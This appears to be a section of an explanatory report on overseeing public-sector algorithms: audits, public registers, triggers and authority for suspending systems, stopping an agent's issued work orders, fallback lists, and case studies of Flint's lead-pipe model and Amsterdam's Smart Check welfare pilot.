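Dutch national auditors have found people involved in decisions, though not always where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported no fully self-learning algorithm that carried out government policy without human intervention. The Court's 2022 audit of nine algorithms included one for housing benefit, which pays automatically when an application meets all the conditions. An official reviews applications that don't meet them or are unclear. This saves time, but the official never sees the applications that the algorithm wrongly approved. Checking a few approved applications at random would show how often the algorithm makes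 this mistake.

Only three of the nine algorithms met all the auditors' basic requirements. The police hadn't checked their system for predicting where crime would happen for bias. Two organizations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organizations. For more than half of these systems, the organizations said they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks. They also had an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

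Dutch cities have had similar trouble putting their policies into practice. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) found that Utrecht had internal rules for responsible use, but staff applied them inconsistently and mostly didn't follow up on or monitor the risks. The council received only general information. After looking closely at five high-impact algorithms, the auditors called for clear indicators and an agreement on what the council should be told, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Persbericht Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025). Good candidates for indicators would be the share of planted errors that staff catch and the results of random checks.

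In Rotterdam, a second audit was less critical than the first but still found internal oversight weak. The audit office's director, Marjolein van Asselt, said that civil servants were making ethical choices that belonged to politicians. In October 2025 the city put revised rules to the council and gave the audit office's report as one reason (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

Cities need policies and inventories, because nobody can audit a ranking that the city doesn't know it has. But a city could have a complete inventory, a signed policy and a named reviewer for every system while its engineers still approve each main in 15 seconds. To check whether staff still decide, future auditors could ask to see the decision log and run their own test of whether reviewers catch errors planted in the ranking.

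### Public algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list describing the algorithms a government uses. The Dutch government launched a national one in December 2022. In early 2025, participation was still voluntary, many public bodies weren't taking part, and the entries were often incomplete and unclear, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025). In 2024, auditors found that only 5% of the national government's AI systems were in the register.

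City and state inventories of algorithms have gaps too. Rotterdam's register listed 20 algorithms when the city's audit office had identified more than 60 that might be risky. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that New York State's inventory had reporting gaps in July 2026, as DiNapoli's auditors had predicted.

WSFL reports that Lebanon, New Hampshire, publishes a list of every AI tool it uses, and that San José, California, reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents. A yearly review is a good time to publish the results of planted errors and random checks, because a list of tools can't show residents whether anyone questions what the tools produce.

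The definitions behind a register can leave out infrastructure. Agencies had to report a tool for New York City's 2021 directory only if it had a "material public effect", defined by its effect on people's rights, benefits and treatment, and used AI or personal information. A spreadsheet that ranks water mains could fail both tests, even though it determines which streets get new pipes. The directory had 21 entries, all based on information from the agencies. None includes a hit rate or the number of outputs staff changed, so a reader of the Homebase entry, for example, can't tell how often workers overrode its results that year.

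Data Responsibly's *A weak example of algorithmic transparency in food inspection* is a fictional teaching case that shows how little a system's description can reveal. Managers give inspectors a score from 1 to 5 for each restaurant, with the top three reasons for it. Nobody explains how a 3 differs from a 4, and the description mentions no evaluation of whether the system finds more violations. Restaurant owners may not know that the score exists.

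Another criticism in the case is that owners cannot appeal before an inspection. Allowing such appeals would be unwise for routine visits, because owners would then know that an inspector is coming. They should be able to have a wrong record corrected afterwards.

An entry for the pipe ranking in the running example could look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | What the register discloses |
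|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks 1,000 pipe segments by the risk of a serious defect, to choose 100 for inspection |
| Decision-maker | The chief engineer; an engineer reviews each segment near the cut-off |
| Data | Age, material and past breaks; many installation dates are estimates; updated June 30, 2026 |
| Weights | Approved by the board in March, with a link to the reasons |
| Supplier and version | The company's name, version 7, and the date of the last change |
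| Test result | The top 100 had 40 defects; sorting by past breaks would have found 33 |
| Staff changes | 20 swaps; 5 of the 20 added segments had a defect, as did 4 of the 10 removed segments that crews checked |
| Planted errors | Staff caught 12 of 20 (95% interval 39% to 78%) and wrongly rejected 6 of 100 sound items |
| Random checks | 2 defects in 30 segments below the cut-off, over three years |
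| Districts | 75 inspections in East and 25 in West |
| Corrections | A phone number for reporting a wrong record, and the time limit for a reply |

A resident of West could see from this that her district gets a quarter of the inspections, and could ask why. A council member could see that staff may be missing more than half of the planted errors. Neither would need to understand how the model works.

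The public entry should leave out some details. A map of every main whose failure could cut off a hospital would help a saboteur, and a list of the restaurants due for inspection next week would give their owners time to clean. The entry can also omit reviewers' names, since the public needs only their job titles and the log records the names.

The staff who run the ranking will usually write the entry, but they have an interest in leaving out a bad year, so someone else should check the figures against the log before the entry goes online.

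## Correcting, suspending and withdrawing the system

Audits help only if someone acts on the results. A utility should decide before launch which results call for action and who may order it. After a bad year, the manager who bought the software and the engineers who dislike it will probably interpret the same figures differently.

### What should trigger action

A falling hit rate is the most obvious trigger, but it needs a threshold. In the running example, the top 100 segments usually contain 40 serious defects. Chance alone would produce 30 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, so 30 is a reasonable threshold for investigating, while a result of 36 is within normal variation.

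Even a large fall in the hit rate doesn't always mean that the ranking has gotten worse, because crews may already have fixed the worst segments. The next top 100 might contain only 20 defects, half as many as before. If the defect rate below the cut-off has also halved, from 6.7% to 3.3%, there are fewer defects left to find, and the top 100 still have six times the defect rate of the rest. If the rate below the cut-off has risen to 8.9%, the missing 20 defects are now ranked below it, and the ranking has gotten worse. Ten random checks a year are too few to distinguish these cases. A quicker test is whether the hit rate of a simple list sorted by past breaks has fallen too.

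Changes in data or conditions, such as a new leak form or higher water pressure, should trigger a check before any results come in, because the effect may take years to show up in the number of breaks.

When the ranking misses a serious failure, an engineer should find out why the main ranked low. If the map was missing a hospital, she should check whether it is missing others. A miss doesn't prove that the system is faulty. Even in Syracuse's tested model, the top 52 blocks included only 7% of those that later had a break.

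The last trigger is staff failing to catch errors they used to catch. If they catch 2 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 3% and 30%. The ranking may be fine, but the board can't count on the review as a safeguard. The director should give reviewers more time or a shorter list, then test them again.

### How a fixed model ages

A ranking can go out of date even when the software works correctly, as illustrated by the overdose model that Sivaraman and colleagues showed to Pennsylvania health officials. Its developers used prescription records from 2018 to 2021 to predict who would die of an overdose within six months. On validation data its AUROC was 0.861, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen person who died above a randomly chosen person who didn't about 86% of the time.

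But the model could only score people in the state's database of controlled prescriptions, so the later shift towards fentanyl probably left more of the people at risk unscored.

An ordinary test might not reveal the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people in a county die of overdoses in a year, 80 of them have prescription records, and the model's high-risk group includes half of those 80, or 40 of the 100 who died. A few years later 100 people die again, but only 40 have records. The model still identifies half of the people with records, so a test using the database shows no decline, but the model now identifies only 20 of the 100. Retraining it on newer prescriptions wouldn't add the people who have none.

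Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure a decline like this, and no health department had used their prototype. One official asked them why the risk score hadn't fallen when its biggest factor had improved. Staff can easily mistake a score for a measure of whether their work is succeeding.

Something similar could happen with pipes. A model trained on decades of iron breaks has few examples of failures in plastic mains, because most plastic mains were still new when the data was collected. As the plastic ages and its joints start to leak, the model may keep ranking those mains low. The hit rate at the top of the list could stay high for years, because there are still bad iron mains to find. Once a year, someone should therefore check what share of all breaks in each pipe material were on mains near the top of the list. Each model version should also have an expiry date, after which the chief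 engineer has to retest it or stop using it.

### Who may order each response

The response should match the size of the problem. The table suggests four levels.

| Response | When | Who may order it | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one item | A wrong record or new fact affects one rank | The reviewer | The records office fixes the source of the error |
| Change the data, model or weights | The same error affects many items, or a simple list does as well | Records office for data, chief engineer for the model, board for weights | Staff test the change on past years and compare the old and new lists |
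| Suspend | A fault may be hiding dangerous items, or nobody knows how far it has spread | The duty manager, at once | The chief engineer reviews the decision within one working day |
| Withdraw | Repeated corrections have failed, or the harm outweighs the benefit | The board, on the director's written advice | Any return needs the same approval as a new system |

The software at the Allegheny County hotline sometimes read a family's past cases as zeros. This fault would have justified suspending the system, because workers couldn't tell from the screen which scores were wrong and so couldn't have corrected them one at a time.

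One person should be able to suspend the system, because a duty manager who sees hospital mains disappearing from the list can't wait for the board to meet. Restarting it should take two people, the chief engineer and someone who has independently checked the repair to the system.

A suspension can also become permanent because nobody gets around to ending it. It should expire after, say, ten working days. The chief engineer then has to restart the system, extend the suspension with a written reason or recommend withdrawal.

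Suspending a pipe ranking briefly does little harm. Syracuse's model identified about seven more blocks over three years than a list of past breaks did, so a month on the simpler list would lose about a fifth of one block. A manager who seriously doubts the data therefore doesn't need to be certain before suspending the ranking. But software that pages crews to a burst needs a replacement that is ready immediately, because an hour without it could mean a flooded street.

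### Stopping work the software has already issued

Suspending a system that only produces a list is simple. But if an AI agent also opens, assigns and closes work orders, the orders it has already issued stay active after someone switches it off. The opinion column in Water Online calls for a stop command, which has to apply to those orders too.

Suppose a utility discovers at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that its software has been matching leak reports to the wrong streets since Monday morning. It has 90 affected tasks:

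| Where the task is | Tasks | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| A crew is already digging | 3 | Phone the crew, make the site safe, then check the address |
| A crew is on the way | 5 | Phone the crew to confirm or redirect it |
| Closed since Monday | 30 | Reopen it until someone confirms the repair |
| Assigned for later | 12 | Put it on hold and tell the crew leader |
| Waiting in the queue | 40 | Put it on hold and check it before release |

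Staff first remove the agent's permission to create, approve or close work orders, or it may issue more while they sort out the existing ones. Someone then saves a copy of the whole list and gives each item to a named person, who decides whether to continue, change or cancel it. At four minutes each, the 90 items take one person six hours, or two people three hours. They should start with the orders for the eight crews in the field.

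Staff should put doubtful tasks on hold rather than cancel them, because cancelling a task may cause a real leak to be overlooked. They also have to check outside the utility's own software, because a contractor may have copied the list into a separate scheduling system, and the agent may have ordered parts or told residents when to expect a crew.

A stop should still let crews make open trenches safe before they leave, and let the duty dispatcher send people to bursts. Twice a year, the utility can put a harmless test job at each stage and time how long the stop takes to reach it. This can reveal, for example, that the contractor's copy is still active an hour later, before such a delay affects real work.

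### A list to fall back on

Crews will still need work the morning after the system is switched off. For pipes, the fallback can be a list sorted by past breaks. For restaurants, the list can start with visits close to their legal deadline and then rank the rest by average past violations, a method that worked about as well as the complex model in Boston's pilot. Staff should save a fresh copy of each list every week somewhere they can open it when the supplier's servers are down.

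The fallback mustn't share the fault that caused the suspension. If the break records are wrong, the last list made before the error is safer than one sorted by past breaks.

Crews should work from the simpler fallback list for one ordinary day every three months. They may find that it has no phone numbers, or that nobody knows who assigns the routes. An inspection office that makes 70 routine visits a day would also get 280 results a year from the fallback list to compare with results from the AI ranking.

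### Flint's lead pipes

A city can also do harm by setting aside a ranking that works. Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014 without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city then had to find and replace its lead and galvanized steel service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main.

Flint's records of its water service lines were on more than 100,000 index cards and a set of hand-marked maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with what crews found. Of 1,489 homes with lines recorded as copper, about a quarter had another material in at least part of the line.

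The researchers built a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous line, mostly from the home's age, value and location. Early crews had dug only where they expected lead, so their results were a poor guide to the rest of the city. So the team persuaded officials to use a water jet and vacuum to inspect a more representative set of homes, for as little as $250 each.

By the end of September 2017, 81.2% of the visits to replace a line had found one that needed replacing. The paper's higher figure of 98% comes from a simulation of what the method could have achieved. The researchers acknowledge that the model had less influence on which homes were chosen for replacement than on which were chosen for inspection, so the 81.2% was not entirely due to the model.

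The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the program, and the crews stopped following the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of a report from The Atlantic, gives the results:

| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |

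(The 70.5% is probably lower than the 81.2% because it includes the cheap inspections.)

The best evidence of bad targeting is where the crews dug. From January to August 2018, they checked 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found lead in 156. In the Second Ward, they checked 1,220 and found lead in 46. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) found the same pattern across voting precincts. That year, crews made 74 excavations in the five precincts with the highest predicted rates of lead and 1,565 in the five where they dug most. The researchers built the model, so they had an interest in the result, but the excavation data were public.

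They also worked out what a low hit rate costs, using Flint's payments of $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds nothing to replace:

cost per replaced line = $5,000 + (1 ÷ hit rate − 1) × $3,000

Each replaced line costs $5,750 at a hit rate of 80% and $22,000 at 15%. The real figure for 2018 was probably lower, because AECOM's plan relied on the cheaper inspections until the city stopped using them midway through the year.

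### How much of the fall came from dropping the model

The two hit rates exaggerate the effect of dropping the model, because Flint was running out of lead pipes. Crews had replaced 9,736 lines by October 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). They had replaced 6,228 of those before 2018, which left only about 3,500 to find from then on. Even if the 10,531 digs in 2018 had found all of them, the hit rate would have been about 33%.

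That is still more than twice as many lines as they did find. On these figures, about 1,900 homes that crews could have reached in 2018 had to wait until 2019 or 2020. The counts come from different sources and may not match exactly. No real model would have found every line, so 1,900 is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

In four of the five precincts where crews dug most, they found less lead than the model had predicted. In one, the model predicted hazardous lines at 14% of homes, but 417 digs found practically none. The model probably overestimated how much lead remained, but it correctly identified which areas to dig first, which was what the crews needed.

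### Reasons and follow-up

The city had some decent reasons for what it did. Its residents had been badly let down, and AECOM's project manager doubted they would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. People complained when crews worked on a neighbor's house and skipped theirs. Officials didn't want to explain to a councillor why there was no work in her ward. The small holes dug with the water jet had also failed to reveal some lead in lines that looked like copper.

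But each of these reasons supports a smaller change than the one Flint made. If the city distrusted the model, it could have planned to check every home eventually and still started with the homes most likely to have lead. If digs were missing lead, it could have dug bigger holes. To be fair to each ward, it could have guaranteed each one a share of the digs. Had the city been required to write down its reasons, someone might have noticed that they supported only smaller changes. Bridge Michigan reported that Flint had stopped seeking the researchers' help for reasons that "remain unknown".

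The handover made things worse. AECOM signed its contract after the previous team had left. Its project manager said the firm had only a map of higher-risk and lower-risk areas, but Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered a score for every address. Schwartz sent five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer.

Nobody followed up in time, either. The hit rate was below 20% in every month of 2018, so comparing it with the model's predictions each month could have revealed the problem by the end of February. The researchers analyzed the data only late in the year, at the request of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was already in court with the city.

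Flint agreed to return to the model in February 2019, according to WKAR's *Scientific Model Will Help Flint Dig Up Bad Water Pipes* (2019). The new terms required the city to work through a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses before digging anywhere else, with limited exceptions, and to report its progress monthly, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. Webb and colleagues found that the hit rate then nearly returned to its earlier level. Using the model had always been compatible with checking every line in the city, which Mayor Karen Weaver still intended to do and Schwartz supported, according to Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019).

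In 2020 the city made the opposite mistake by refusing to dig at nearly all of the 180 homes in two newer neighborhoods, because it thought lead was very unlikely there. Its documents showed only what contractors had planned to install, and three of eight earlier digs in those neighborhoods had found hazardous lines. The judge ordered the city to do the work and wrote that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority". A low rank can justify checking a home later, but it doesn't cancel a duty to check it. The program has since finished, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*.

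### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam handled the end of its system much better, although the system performed worse. The city's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of them. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software meant to take over the caseworkers' selection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

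The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. In a first test in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

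The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few public bodies do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The data team then reweighted the past cases used to train the model until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city then piloted Smart Check on real applications, with an employee checking the ones it flagged. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city had promised to decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. It decided that it was not, and concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough to keep. Some biases remained, including one against women. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the investigation, called the pilot "ultimately a failure".

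The correction worked on old cases but fell short on new applicants. A utility that changes its weights or retrains its model should therefore try the new version on a small part of the real work before relying on it everywhere.

Some critics wouldn't have accepted Smart Check even if it had passed. The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Tests for bias can't settle that objection, so it is better to decide whether a use is acceptable before spending years making it accurate.

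Ending the pilot also left the first selection with the caseworkers, who had a bias of their own. The city at least knows about that bias and could repeat the test on their decisions every year.
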